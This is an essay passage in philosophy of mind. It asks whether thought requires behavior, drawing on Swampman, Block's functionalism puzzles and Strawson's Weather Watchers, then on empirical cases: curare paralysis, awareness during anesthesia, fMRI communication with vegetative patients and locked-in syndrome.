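Donald Davidson described such an accident in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It destroys his body, and by coincidence the tree's molecules form an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognize Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy there. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson denies that Swampman recognizes anyone, because it has never met these people, and denies that it has any thoughts at all. He used the story to support his view that what people think depends on their past dealings with things in the world.

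Other philosophers have used the story as an objection to Millikan and Papineau, whose theories also seem to imply that Swampman doesn't think, even though he behaves just as Davidson would. On the same theories, the paralyzed woman does think, despite her lack of behavior. Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts while he works at Davidson's desk. It is equally hard to believe that the woman's duplicate, silently going through the same steps at the same time, isn't doing the sum.

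Millikan accepts that Swampman has no thoughts when he first appears. Some categories do depend on history. Another comment on Schwitzgebel's post gives the example of a mutant bear that is physically just like a polar bear but isn't one, because it was born to grizzlies. But this shows only that thinking *could* depend on history. We have reason to classify animals by descent, but it is less clear that we have a similar reason to use history to classify what happens in someone's head during an arithmetic problem.

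Papineau replies that he means his theory as a discovery about what beliefs are, like the discovery that water is H₂O, and not as an analysis of the ordinary concept of belief. An imaginary liquid that looked and tasted like water would not refute the chemists, and there are no actual Swampmen for his theory to explain. This is a reasonable defense against an argument that rests only on intuition. But the chemists could point to how much the composition of water explains. Swampman's present brain explains what he writes just as well as Davidson's would have. History explains how Davidson came to have such a brain, but that may not be enough to show that Davidson thinks and Swampman doesn't.

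One could also say that Swampman lacks only some of Davidson's thoughts. Block discusses a new cell-for-cell duplicate of someone who remembers his bar mitzvah. The duplicate doesn't remember having one, because he never had one. Block therefore takes functionalism to apply only to "narrow" mental states, which depend on what is inside the person. Lewis makes a similar distinction with the example of Pierre, who has heard that a city called "Londres" is pretty. Pierre's belief is about London partly because of his situation. If he had been the same psychologically but had heard the name used for Bristol, his belief would have been about Bristol. Swampman could have the narrow belief without any connection to either city. And multiplying 17 by 19 doesn't seem to require acquaintance with any particular place or person.

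Supporters of selection theories can add that learning is a kind of selection, so Swampman may soon start to have thoughts, though it is hard to say when the first one would come. The woman's duplicate would have to learn without acting, perhaps by finding that some of her expectations about what she hears are more reliable than others.

### Roles that lead only to other thoughts

A functionalist can avoid relying on a species or a past by defining a thought by its role in the thinker and letting much of that role be internal. Lewis points out, for instance, that besides making people wince, pain leads them to judge that they are in pain and enables them to recognize the feeling the next time they have it.

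Such an account can cover the woman in two ways. It can require only that a state play most of the role. Lewis says we should let a mental term apply to whatever comes near enough to playing the role. Or it can leave bodily output out of the role altogether.

Block gives a toy example of a functional description, a machine that sells Cokes for a dime and has two states. In the first state, if someone puts in a nickel, the machine dispenses nothing and goes into the second state. If they put in a dime, it dispenses a Coke and stays in the first. In the second state, it dispenses a Coke for a nickel, or a Coke and a nickel in change for a dime, and then returns to the first state.

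If we delete everything about what the machine dispenses, the states still differ, because a dime moves the machine out of the second state but not the first. Their roles are much less distinctive, though. If we also stop specifying that the inputs are coins, the same description fits a lamp with one button that switches it between off and on and another that always turns it off. A mind has a much richer pattern of states, so many fewer things will match it by accident. But it is still an open question whether a pattern alone can make something a thought about birds or numbers.

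### Block's problem about inputs and outputs

Block has also used paralyzed people and brains in vats to argue against behavioral definitions of the mind. If a brain kept alive in a vat could think, it would do so without a body to respond with. Functionalists can accommodate such a brain more easily than behaviorists, but whether they can depends on what they count as an output. Block distinguishes functionalists who define mental states by common sense from those who rely on scientific psychology. The first group describes outputs as movements of body parts, which the brain in the vat lacks. The second may count signals in motor neurons as outputs, and the brain could have those. Since such signals are brain activity, a thinker can have outputs without any behavior on this version of functionalism.

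Block argues that no way of describing inputs and outputs will include all thinkers and only thinkers. Descriptions in terms of arm and leg movements exclude snake-like creatures and creatures that communicate by strong magnetic fields, and those in terms of neural signals exclude anything without neurons. A list of every species' outputs might be infinitely long, and it would not show what all creatures in pain have in common. Terms such as "punching the offending person" would not help functionalists, because these terms refer to minds, which functionalists set out to define in nonmental terms.

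Functionalists could instead number the outputs and require only the right pattern of causes. Block objects that a wealthy sheik could then give Bolivia's economy the same functional organization as a person by arranging its credits, debits and other financial quantities. Block takes for granted that the economy would still not have a mind.

Block imagines someone so badly burned that he communicates best by altering the electrical activity of his brain in Morse code. An exciting thought produces a dot and a dull one produces a dash, so his brain is part of his output device. Functionalists hold that mental states can have indefinitely many physical forms with nothing physical in common, and Block concludes that the same must be true of outputs. He thinks functionalists should give some indication of how a suitable description of outputs is possible, though he doesn't regard his argument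 as a conclusive refutation.

Lewis suggests a way of describing behavior that might help. When a player kicks a ball to a teammate, her foot moves in such a way that *if* she were on a flat surface in normal gravity, with a ball in front of her and a teammate some distance away, the ball would come within the teammate's reach. This description doesn't mention her mind, and it could be true of an alien in free fall with some sort of foot. One could likewise say of the burned man that the changes in his brain activity would spell out words if someone attached a suitable decoder. But this raises the difficulty about prostheses again, because the distinction between devices that transmit an answer and devices that supply it applies only if there is already an answer inside to transmit.

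Block's argument makes it doubtful that thinking requires any particular kind of behavior, but it doesn't show that a thinker could have no outputs at all. A functionalist who wants to allow for thinkers without outputs could use inputs to distinguish thoughts from states of the Bolivian economy. The built creature's count goes up when a bird flies past its eyes, and this affects what it expects and remembers. This connection to the world is more than an abstract pattern, although Block's problem about describing inputs remains. A brain in a vat with no inputs or outputs, or a piece of isolated brain tissue, would have no such connection between its present states and the world, so a functionalist who thought it could have thoughts about birds might have to appeal to its past.

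## Strawson's Weather Watchers, who cannot behave at all

The built creature that counts birds resembles the Weather Watchers, a race of imaginary beings Strawson describes in *Mental Reality* (1994). They are intelligent, rooted to the surface of their planet, and deeply interested in the local weather. Strawson grants them sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs, desires, and a conception of a world that exists whether or not anyone perceives it. But they have no means of behaving and no disposition to behave.

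Suppose one of them sees dark clouds building in the west one afternoon. It remembers that clouds like these once brought hail, works out that the hail will arrive before dark, and hopes that it is wrong. When the wind changes and the clouds drift north, it is relieved, though someone watching it all afternoon would have seen no behavior.

Putnam's X-worlders, who feel pain and never show it, have working muscles and hold them still, whereas a Weather Watcher has no behavior to suppress. The paralyzed woman once could have said "323", and other human beings still can, but no Weather Watcher can do anything of the kind. So a philosopher who wants to tie a Weather Watcher's thoughts to behavior cannot appeal to behavior it suppresses or to what other members of its species can do.

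### The argument

The story supports an argument against any behavioral requirement on the mind:

1. If thinking, believing or wanting requires behavior or a disposition to behave, then nothing could think, believe or want without one or the other.
2. The Weather Watchers, as described, think, believe and want, but they neither behave nor have any disposition to behave.
3. The description is coherent.
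4. If the description is coherent, there could be such beings.
5. So thinking, believing and wanting do not require behavior or a disposition to behave.

Step 1 defines "requires," and step 2 reports what Strawson stipulates. Critics therefore have to deny either that his description is coherent or that its coherence shows that such beings are possible.

Putnam reviewed *Mental Reality* in the *London Review of Books*. He disagreed with it "wholly or in large part" but considered it a genuine contribution to philosophy, and he advised anyone lecturing on the philosophy of mind to discuss it. He may not have disagreed with the claim about behavior, since he had argued in the 1960s that pain doesn't require any. Michael Smith, known for his work on desire and action, responded to the story in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998), part of a journal symposium on the book. Strawson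 answered him and three other critics in *Replies to Noam Chomsky, Pierre Jacob, Michael Smith, and Paul Snowdon* (1998).

### Experience as the mark of a mental being

A shrub and a Weather Watcher look equally inert, so anyone who says that only one of them has a mind needs a test other than behavior. Strawson's test is a present capacity for experience, which is how he defines a mental being, and he holds that only mental beings have mental properties. He thinks the line between beings with and without experience is sharp, although nobody can be sure where it falls among viruses, amoebas, grubs and insects. Blackwell's synopsis of the book calls his position "naturalized Cartesianism", which combines the materialist view that the mind is wholly physical with the idea that experience is what is distinctively mental.

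If experience is what matters, behavior isn't sufficient for a mind either. Strawson imagines a machine that sorts circles from squares using a round hole and a square hole, sized so that discs fall only through one and squares only through the other. A clockwork machine that first moves the shapes into position can also sort them, as can one that inspects them with an electronic sensor. At the far end of the range is a living thing that sorts them too, and responds to light much as people do, but has no experience of any kind. We call the ability to sort shapes mental in our own case, but most of us are reluctant to call it mental in any of these.

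Strawson accepts two ways of describing a machine that has no experience but seems to sort shapes or play chess as people do. One can say that the machine has the same ability as people, but that the ability counts as mental only in a being with experience. Or one can say that the machine doesn't really sort shapes or play chess in the sense in which people do, because doing so involves having certain experiences or being disposed to have them. The second description is more natural for some abilities than others. Few people would say that a machine is really kind if it gives kind answers to personal questions but experiences nothing. Strawson says it would be foolish to deny that an artificial machine could have experience.

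He also admits that in making experience the test of thinking he is "expounding an intuition, not offering an argument". His test excludes the sorting machines, but someone who thinks that calculation is thinking wherever it occurs can reject the intuition. The Weather Watchers both calculate and feel, so they pass either test, and only a behaviorist has to deny that they think.

But a toothache is an experience and not a thought, so the Weather Watchers need experiences that are also thoughts. In *Language without communication intention*, written in the 1980s, Strawson (2018) argues that humans have such experiences. Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, listen to the news in French. They hear the same sounds, but Jacques's experience is quite different because he can't help hearing them as meaning that this or that has happened. Strawson calls this "understanding-experience".

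A follower of Ryle will reply that a feeling of understanding is not understanding. People sometimes feel that they have followed a proof and then find that they can't explain a single step. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks the feeling is enough. But a Weather Watcher can also wrongly feel that it understands, and it can discover this without moving. If it concludes that hail will arrive before dark, and later notices that it thought the clouds were moving at twice their real speed, it has corrected a mistake and can apply the lesson to the next storm. Ryle looks for the same sorts of things in an intelligent chess player, but the Weather Watcher does them without any outward behavior.

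### Wanting something and being unable to act

Desire seems the hardest of the Weather Watchers' states to separate from behavior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory of desire says that only dispositions to act are essential to it. If Nora desires tea, she is disposed to get herself some, and her tendencies to think about tea and to feel good at the prospect of it are merely associated effects. On this theory, a Weather Watcher cannot want sun, and so perhaps cannot hope for it.

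Strawson points out that people want many things they believe they cannot influence. A football supporter wants her team to win, and a farmer wants rain. Roughley adds the case of a mother who wants her child to apologize without being prompted. If she did anything to bring about the apology, she would not get what she wanted.

These examples are less decisive than they look, because an action-based theorist can say that the supporter and the farmer are each disposed to act on a suitable belief. The supporter would probably press a button that guaranteed a win, if she believed there was one and had no scruples about cheating, and the farmer would certainly press one for rain. The mother is a better counterexample, since no button would serve her purpose, although she might still refrain from interrupting the child. The human cases show that people can want what they have no way of getting,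 but Strawson needs the Weather Watchers to show that something could have wants without any tendency to act on them.

According to Roughley, Strawson begins his account of desire with what he calls a tautology, that the only essential element in desire is wanting or liking something. Strawson then ties wanting closely to pleasure and displeasure, and suggests that a reliable tendency to react to something with either may be enough for having a desire about it. A Weather Watcher that is relieved when the clouds drift north, and would have been miserable had they stayed, meets this condition.

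Roughley agrees that the story defeats the idea that wanting is a disposition to act, but he rejects Strawson's alternative, which ties wanting to pleasure. Action and pleasure are both typical effects of wanting in human beings, and he sees no reason to treat only one as essential. Someone can want fame after death without expecting to enjoy it. Jock wants to jog before breakfast and take cold showers because he wants to be healthy, but he may never come to like either. A tendency to feel pleasure isn't sufficient for desire either. Some experience available only on Alpha Centauri might delight us, but we can hardly be said to want it if we have no idea what it is.

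Roughley then imagines "Disaffected Weather Watchers", who have also lost all positive and negative feeling. They still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them, though the result doesn't matter to them. Roughley borrows Anthony Kenny's suggestion that to want something is to have an attitude one could express by saying "Let it be the case that p". The Disaffected Weather Watchers have this attitude, so on Roughley's view they want things. He concedes that we might not call this "wanting" in the everyday sense.

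He is not obviously right. If a creature would be no more pleased by sun than by hail, and would do nothing to bring about either, its "Let it be sunny" seems rather like a prediction in the wrong grammatical mood. Jock's dislike of cold showers doesn't help, because he wants them for his health, which he presumably does care about. Perhaps a creature can have some wants without feeling if it has others with feeling. But neither philosopher thinks that desire requires action. They disagree about what it requires instead, and the ordinary Weather Watchers, who have feelings, meet both of their conditions.

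A defender of the action-based theory can still say that the Weather Watchers have only wishes. English distinguishes wishing for sun from wanting it enough to do something. If the defender is right, Strawson was wrong to attribute desires to his creatures, but they would still remember, predict and calculate, and an account of thinking could leave their desires out. Roughley also treats belief as more basic than desire. He holds that anything that wants must be able to believe, since it must grasp what it is for something to be the case, whereas a believer arguably need not want anything.

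### Knowing about places without going anywhere

Another objection is that the Weather Watchers, who have never turned, reached or walked, would have a stream of colors and sounds but no reason to treat it as a view of an objective world. Hearing thunder on one's left seems to be, in part, knowing which way to turn to face it. Children learn that a tree is still there when they aren't looking by walking away and coming back.

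A creature that watches the sky, however, can see things move even if it cannot move itself. When a storm cloud passes behind a hill, thunder continues from that direction, and the cloud comes out on the other side about when one would expect from its speed. A Weather Watcher that predicted this would be treating the cloud as something that continues to exist out of sight. It could learn that the hill is farther away than a certain boulder because approaching rain hides the hill first. It could even work out its own location, since it gets wet when the rain reaches one particular spot.

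This answers the claim that a rooted creature could have no evidence of a spatial world. It doesn't quite answer someone who thinks that readiness to move is part of what "left" and "near" mean. On that view, the Weather Watcher may have mastered a three-dimensional pattern without experiencing it as the space around it. Noë's appeal to practical know-how would not help the Weather Watcher, which has had no practice. But how human beings acquire a concept is a separate question from what it takes to have it, as with Ryle's point that children learn to talk aloud before they talk silently. Strawson treats a similar question about imaginary beings this way, saying that how they came to have their abilities does not matter so long as they have them.

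If the objection succeeded, it would show that the Weather Watchers couldn't have thoughts about clouds and hills, but it would not obviously show that they couldn't do arithmetic. A creature that couldn't locate a flash of lightning could still count the seconds until the thunder, notice that the interval was shrinking by a third each time, and work out the next one. Its conception of an objective world would be thin, but its prediction could still be right or wrong.

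### What their thoughts are about

When a woman takes an umbrella, her action helps us decide whether she expects rain. A Weather Watcher does nothing that could give us evidence of what it thinks. A more serious worry is about what gives its thoughts their content. If a thought never guides action, perhaps nothing makes it a thought about hail rather than about the dark patches in the creature's visual field.

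Strawson describes a computer program that represents the economy of Panama in charts. If somebody interpreted the shapes on the screen differently, the same program might serve equally well as a model of wind flowing round the Outer Hebrides, a group of Scottish islands. Considered simply as a computation, it is no more about one than the other. Strawson thinks the same is true of any brain process that involves no experience. He imagines detaching a dreamless sleeper's brain and wiring it to a machine that turns its activity into a light show. He says the brain's activity is no more intrinsically about water or olives than about patterns of light.

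So Strawson cannot say that the pattern of causes inside a Weather Watcher gives its thoughts their content, and he relies on experience again. Schiller, in *Phenomenal Dispositions*, describes the general position, phenomenal intentionality, which holds that what it is like to think a conscious thought determines what the thought is about. Schiller counts Strawson among those who take this to be the basic way that mental states are about things. If they are right, a Weather Watcher's thought about hail has its content when it occurs, regardless of what, if anything, it leads to.

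How a thought feels probably cannot settle what it is about. Two substances might look and feel exactly like hail, and thoughts about them could feel the same. Behavior would not settle which substance a thought is about either, since people would take shelter from both. The answer more likely depends on which substance the thinker has encountered, and Weather Watchers encounter things. A theorist who derives content from natural selection would also ask whether states like theirs ever guided anyone's behavior. Someone who accepts neither history nor experience as a source of content has a stronger case against the Weather Watchers, but must also explain how action could determine content any better, since people could tell from Anna's umbrella what she believed only if they already knew what she wanted.

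Standing beliefs are more exposed to the objection than conscious thoughts. Schiller argues that any account of belief has to explain its role in action, and he gives a case where belief and conscious judgment conflict. Tom always puts his office keys back in his pocket after using the exercise bike. Today he leaves them in the cupholder and sets off for his office. Schiller thinks Tom believes his keys are in his pocket, because that belief explains why he is walking to a locked door, even though Tom is disposed to judge that they are not there if the question occurs to him.

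If acting on this belief is all that makes it Tom's, no Weather Watcher could have a belief of this kind. This limits the story, but only for beliefs that show up in action and not in judgment. A Weather Watcher could still have every belief it would affirm to itself on considering the matter. Strawson can easily accept the limit, since he already doubts that a standing belief is, strictly speaking, a mental phenomenon.

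### Whether attending to something is behaving

A Weather Watcher can presumably turn its attention from the clouds to a distant rumble, or try to recall how last week's storm began. Both seem to be actions. If they are, then perhaps Strawson has described a thinker whose behavior is entirely mental, rather than one with no capacity for behavior.

Action and behavior are different, though. Snoring is behavior because it is observable output, but nobody does it on purpose. Working out 17 times 19 in one's head is an action, since one can decide to do it, put it off or abandon it, but it produces no output. A Weather Watcher concentrating on a rumble likewise acts without behaving. Strawson's paper on language gives an imaginary example of output without action. A community he calls the As think in eighteenth-century English, and from time to time their thoughts come out of their mouths as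 spoken sentences. Because they cannot start or stop this and never intend to tell anyone anything, their speech is behavior but not action.

If "behavior" included mental acts, the claim that thinking requires a capacity for behavior would be true of anyone who does sums, but only because doing sums would count as behavior. A thinker could meet the requirement just by thinking, so it wouldn't tie thought to anything outside thought. The same difficulty arose with Ryle's skater, who tells himself that the ice is thin.

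A related but more interesting claim is that thinking requires *agency*, some power to direct one's own mind. The Weather Watchers don't refute this claim if they have that power. Strawson gives mental agency a small part in thinking. He points out that thoughts often just occur to people, and he has argued elsewhere that what we do on purpose is mostly preparatory, such as setting our minds to a problem, concentrating, or clearing our heads. We don't control whether the answer then comes. On this view, there could be Weather Watchers who never direct their attention and whose thoughts about the weather simply occur to them, each following sensibly from the last.

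Such a creature might realize that hail was coming. It is harder to imagine the creature doing a long multiplication, which seems to need somebody to keep track of the place and go back when a step is wrong. Perhaps this could also happen automatically, as when a practiced reader corrects a misreading without deciding to. Either way, the question is about control over one's thoughts, and a creature could have a great deal of that control without having any muscles to control.

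Mental agency gives the action-based theory of desire another possible defense. If a Weather Watcher can try to concentrate, perhaps it can also try, by silent effort, to make the hail go away, even though it can't succeed. A theorist could then say that to want sun is to be disposed to make such an effort. But an intelligent Weather Watcher would soon learn that its efforts have no effect, and though it would presumably stop trying, it would go on hoping for sun.

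### From an imagined case to a possible one

Some philosophers distrust all stories of this kind. Strawson defends them in his paper on language, where he too builds his creatures by removing features from human beings. He argues that if somebody claims two *concepts* are inseparable, any logically possible case is a fair test of the claim, however remote from real life. Strange cases, he says, "are not an indulgence", because they are practically the only way to find out where a concept stops applying. He grants that it is sometimes hard to know how to interpret them.

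The Weather Watchers seem perfectly intelligible, which is some evidence that they are possible but not proof, because a description can contain a contradiction that nobody notices. For example, a village barber who shaves all and only the villagers who don't shave themselves sounds like an ordinary man. But no villager could fit that description, because he would have to shave himself if and only if he didn't.

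This story also calls for caution because the easiest way to imagine being a Weather Watcher is to imagine lying still in a field, looking at the clouds. That is the experience of a person who could get up, and adding "and I can't move, and never could" doesn't change the experience being imagined. If perceiving a cloud as overhead depends on bodily know-how, the imaginer brings that know-how along without noticing, so the exercise can't show that a creature could perceive the cloud that way without it.

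This seems a good objection to relying on the picture, but it is weaker against the description, which we can examine sentence by sentence. Two lines of reasoning produce the contradiction in the barber case. Nobody seems to have found a comparable contradiction in "It expected hail and had no means of doing anything about it". Critics have instead proposed theories about desire, space or content that would make the sentence false, so the question is whether those theories are more credible than the sentence. For the theory that desire is a disposition to act, Strawson's main target, the answer is at least unclear.

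The story also has less force against a claim that isn't about concepts. A philosopher might propose that thinking is a process that controls movement and present this as a discovery, as Papineau does with his theory of belief. The Weather Watchers prove little against such a claim, because people can coherently describe something impossible. Before anyone knew water's composition, people could coherently describe water without hydrogen, though no such water could have existed. Real people who cannot move are better evidence against the claim.

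### Why anything would evolve this way

Brains use a lot of energy, and a creature that can do nothing about the hail gains nothing by predicting it, so natural selection would not favor a brain that made such predictions. People have linked minds with movement since antiquity. According to *Plants Sense. But Only Animals Perceive*, Aristotle held that plants are alive but can't sense, and he seems to have reasoned that creatures that sense also feel desires such as hunger and thirst. Desire moves an animal to go after things, which a rooted plant can't do.

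All this makes it unlikely that an explorer will ever meet a Weather Watcher, but it has no bearing on whether one could exist, since things can exist that selection would not have produced. The Weather Watchers might descend from creatures that moved about and gradually took root, or somebody might have made them. Strawson attaches little importance to origins in other cases. He mentions a computer that a burst of radiation from outer space has accidentally "programmed", which then follows the rules of logic as well as anyone. He doesn't count that computer as a mental being because it experiences nothing, not because of its origin.

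If minds on Earth evolved because they helped animals move in useful ways, then the fact that a living thing, such as a shrub, never moves is some evidence that it has no mind.

### Whether the case refutes functionalism

If functionalism requires each of a thinker's states to tend to produce some behavior in that thinker, the Weather Watchers are a counterexample, provided they are possible. They have stimulation and mental states but no behavior.

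Few functionalists need to insist that wanting requires a capacity to act. Roughley lists the typical effects of wanting something. People try to bring it about, find out whether it has happened and talk about it. They also notice whatever bears on it, imagine it without meaning to, and feel pleased or disappointed at the result. He remarks that D. M. Armstrong, who concentrated on action, gave an inadequate account of wanting even by functionalist standards. A Weather Watcher that wants sun will notice each gap in the clouds, picture a clear evening and be pleased if it gets one. A functionalist can say that these effects are enough for its state to count as wanting.

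The Weather Watchers raise a different problem for Lewis. He compares his madman with other human beings, but there is no normal population of Weather Watchers to use for comparison, because none of them has hopes that lead to behavior. He could compare them with human beings, if the relevant parts of their brains were like ours, or he could say that their states play roles similar enough to those of human states to deserve the same names. Otherwise he would have to deny that they hope for anything.

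A functionalist might require only that every type of experience come with *some* dispositions, whether to behave, think or feel. The Weather Watchers meet this requirement. To refute this view, Strawson would need a creature whose pain had no tendency to affect anything else in its mind, which is much harder to make sense of than a creature that can't move.

So the story is a problem for functionalists who insist on bodily output, but other functionalists can accept it as it stands, though they will still disagree with Strawson about minds. Suppose someone permanently removed a Weather Watcher's capacity for experience and left the rest of its brain working as before. Its states would still cause one another in the same pattern, and it would still, in some sense, predict hail. Many functionalists would say it was still thinking, if they agreed that experience could be removed this way at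 all, while Strawson would say it no longer had a mind.

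## Thought in people who cannot move

The Weather Watchers are imaginary, but doctors have treated many people who could think but not move. Some recovered and described the experience, and others answered questions through changes in their brain activity. These cases are limited evidence about whether thinking requires any capacity for behavior, because nearly all of these people once moved normally and all of them have human brains.

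### Scott Smith under curare

Curare is a plant poison that paralyzes by blocking the receptors through which nerves make muscles contract. Nineteenth-century physiologists used it to keep laboratory animals still, and many people assumed it also dulled pain. The French physiologist Claude Bernard gave two reasons for doubting that it did, according to *Making the anaesthetised animal into a boundary object*, a study of the 1875 British inquiry into animal experiments. When he kept the drug out of one of a frog's limbs, the limb still reacted to pricks. People who had survived curare poisoning also said they had been conscious the whole time.

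By the 1940s, anesthesiologists were using curare to relax patients' muscles during surgery, and some gave it to infants and children without any other drug. Those old enough to talk said they had felt everything but could not cry out, according to UCSF's *The Flying Death and Other Adventures in Anesthesia* (2016).

On January 10, 1946, the anesthesiologist Scott Smith had his colleagues paralyze him with a purified extract of curare. The Curious Clinicians podcast episode *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself* gives the timings from the group's 1947 paper. The injections began at 2:11 pm. By 2:20 Smith could not speak but could still nod and twitch his fingers. At 2:26 he was still signaling correct answers to questions, and he felt pain when his colleagues tested for it. Over the next 20 minutes he lost all voluntary movement. His colleagues put a breathing tube into his windpipe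 at 2:45 and gave him a drug to reverse the paralysis at 2:51. By 6 pm he felt weak but otherwise roughly normal.

Thirty years later, Smith told an interviewer that he had felt as if he were drowning. He would have given anything for one deep breath, and the few seconds it took to insert the tube seemed unusually long.

While a drug had paralyzed Smith's speech muscles, he went on wanting to breathe and noticing how long things took. This is hard to reconcile with Watson's view that thinking is largely a matter of tiny speech movements. Smith remembered the tube going in, which happened while he was paralyzed, and he had answered correctly for as long as he could respond. Both facts are evidence against the possibility that he was unconscious and his brain invented the memories as the drug wore off. He recalled more panic than reasoning, so his recollections are better evidence of feeling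 and wishing than of anything like arithmetic.

Higher Plane of Anesthesia's *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1* describes another experiment, from 2015, in which researchers paralyzed ten awake anesthesia providers but kept the drugs out of one arm so that they could answer questions with hand signals. One of them expected to die, but under one of the two drugs, paralysis felt no different from lying comfortably at rest. In *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026) analyzed EEG recordings from six volunteers who were completely paralyzed while awake. They found that most measures of awareness that don't require a person to follow commands misclassified the volunteers as unaware.

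A behaviorist could also reply that although Smith could not have answered a question at 2:40, he could have answered it at six o'clock. Lewis pointed out that some dispositions take time to manifest, so perhaps Smith was disposed all along to say what he was thinking, with a delay of a few hours. However, this reply makes what was going on in him at 2:40 depend on whether he would remember it later. If his colleagues had given him a drug that prevented him from forming memories, he would have had nothing to report, but he would surely still have been desperate to breathe.

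### Squeezing a hand during surgery

Surgical patients often cannot move. According to Halder and colleagues, anesthesiologists use paralyzing drugs in 62% of general anesthetics, along with other drugs meant to keep the patient unconscious. In the 1970s, an anesthesiologist named Tunstall introduced a way to check whether the drugs meant to cause unconsciousness are working. He inflated a cuff around one arm before giving the paralyzing drug, to keep it out of the forearm. The anesthesiologist can then ask the patient to squeeze a hand during the operation.

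A 2026 review, *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responded with a hand squeeze at some point while going under or during anesthesia. Estimates for a single moment are lower. In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, Robert Sanders and colleagues (2017) tested 260 patients just after doctors had inserted a breathing tube. Twelve responded, and five of them squeezed again to indicate pain.

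Patients rarely remember any of this. About one in 900 recalls being aware during an operation, a figure Halder and colleagues also give. So most patients who squeeze have no disposition to say afterwards what they heard or felt, and the behaviorist's reply about Smith does not apply to them.

Patients who squeeze a hand when asked are still showing behavior. But suppose the anesthesiologist had not put a cuff on one of these patients to keep the paralyzing drug out of her arm. Her brain would have received the same drugs and the same words. She would have been unable to squeeze, but it is hard to believe she would not have understood the request, since the cuff affects only her arm. If that is right, some patients without cuffs understand what people say to them while unable to move at all.

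It is less clear how much thinking this involves. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (2025) notes that patients do not spontaneously move the free hand to alert anyone. This is strange, because somebody who realized that she was awake in the middle of an operation would be expected to wave. Perhaps these patients are comfortable and see no reason to, or perhaps the drugs leave them able to understand a request but not to form a plan of their own. Squeezing twice for pain takes a little more thought than obeying a command, because the patient has to consider how she feels and remember the code, but it takes less than working out 17 times 19.

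### Imagining tennis on command

A better test of thinking would ask the patient to do something that takes longer and requires no movement. Adrian Owen and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, gave such a test to a 23-year-old woman who had been diagnosed as vegetative, five months after a road accident. People in a vegetative state have periods when their eyes are open, but they show no sign of being aware of themselves or their surroundings. The researchers put her in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain, and asked her to imagine playing tennis for half a minute at a time. On other trials, they asked her to imagine walking through the rooms of her home. In healthy people, imagining tennis activates the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements, and imagining a walk through the house activates a different set of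 regions. The woman's brain showed the same pattern as theirs for each task when she was asked to do it.

Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have triggered the activity automatically, without her deciding to imagine anything. The worry is reasonable because some unresponsive patients' brains react to speech although nothing indicates that the patients are consciously following it. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* puts such patients in a separate category for this reason. But an automatic reaction to a word would probably not last for half a minute and then stop when the researchers told her to rest.

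Martin Monti, Audrey Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2010) gave a stronger answer in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*. They tested 54 patients with severe brain injuries, and five could produce the two patterns on request. They then asked one of the five, a young man injured in an accident five years earlier, six questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. They asked him to imagine tennis for one answer and his home for the other. The cue was always the word "answer", so it could not have determined which pattern appeared. He answered five questions correctly, and on the sixth the scanner detected almost no sign of either pattern. Nobody had managed to communicate with him at the bedside.

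The man had to understand each question, recall the fact, remember the code and keep up the right kind of imagery. Some of this is what Ryle would look for in a person who knows his father's name. The man did it all without moving, and the researchers could recognize it in the scans only because they had already learned what the two patterns mean from healthy volunteers, who can talk.

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, combined data from six centers on 353 adults. Each had a standard bedside examination and, within a week of it, a test of command-following by fMRI, EEG (electrical recording from the scalp) or both. People with cognitive motor dissociation respond to commands with brain activity but not with movement.

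| Result of the bedside examination | Patients | Followed commands on fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Some signs of awareness, but no response to commands | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Visible response to commands | 112 | 43 (38%) |

The first two rows together give 60 of 241 patients, or 25%, which is the source of the often repeated figure of one in four. *Can she hear me?*, a 2026 article, applies that figure to patients diagnosed as vegetative, but the figure for coma and vegetative state is one in five.

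Examiners had seen or heard all 112 patients in the last row follow commands or speak intelligibly, but the brain tests missed 69 of them. Bodien and colleagues suggest several reasons. The brain tests require patients to keep up a mental task for minutes, which takes more memory and attention than closing their eyes when a doctor asks. The researchers also set strict criteria to avoid false positives. Patients with these injuries drift in and out of alertness, so they may be tested when they are less alert. The tests also missed some healthy people in earlier studies, with detection rates between 70% and 100%.

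A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a patient is not thinking. The tests detected only 38% of the responsive patients who could follow commands. If they detected the same share among unresponsive patients, the 60 they found would imply about 156 who could follow commands, or nearly two-thirds of the 241 tested. This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether the tests work equally well in the two groups, the patients were not a random sample, and the rates at individual centers ranged from 2% to 45%.

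These patients are also imperfect examples of thinkers without behavior. Many people in a vegetative state grimace, turn their eyes or withdraw a hand from a pinch. The patients in the second row do more, such as following a moving object with their eyes. None of these patients moves in response to commands. Monti and colleagues examined their five patients again at the bedside after the scans and found some sign of awareness in three and no voluntary behavior in the other two.

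### Locked-in patients

Classic locked-in syndrome usually results from damage to the pons, a part of the brainstem, which cuts off the brain's signals to almost all the muscles. Most people with the syndrome can still blink and move their eyes up and down. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, can gradually reach a similar state. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor who had locked-in syndrome, dictated *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997) by blinking one eyelid when an assistant reached the right letter of the alphabet. Blinking in code is very expressive behavior, so Bauby is not a counterexample to any behavioral requirement a philosopher is likely to hold.

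People in the complete locked-in state also lose their eye movements. In *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*, Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024) note that this makes it impossible to detect by ordinary means even that the person is conscious. The state has no agreed clinical definition. In practice, doctors regard people as completely locked in when nobody can find a way for them to communicate, so they may still be able to move some muscle that nobody has checked.

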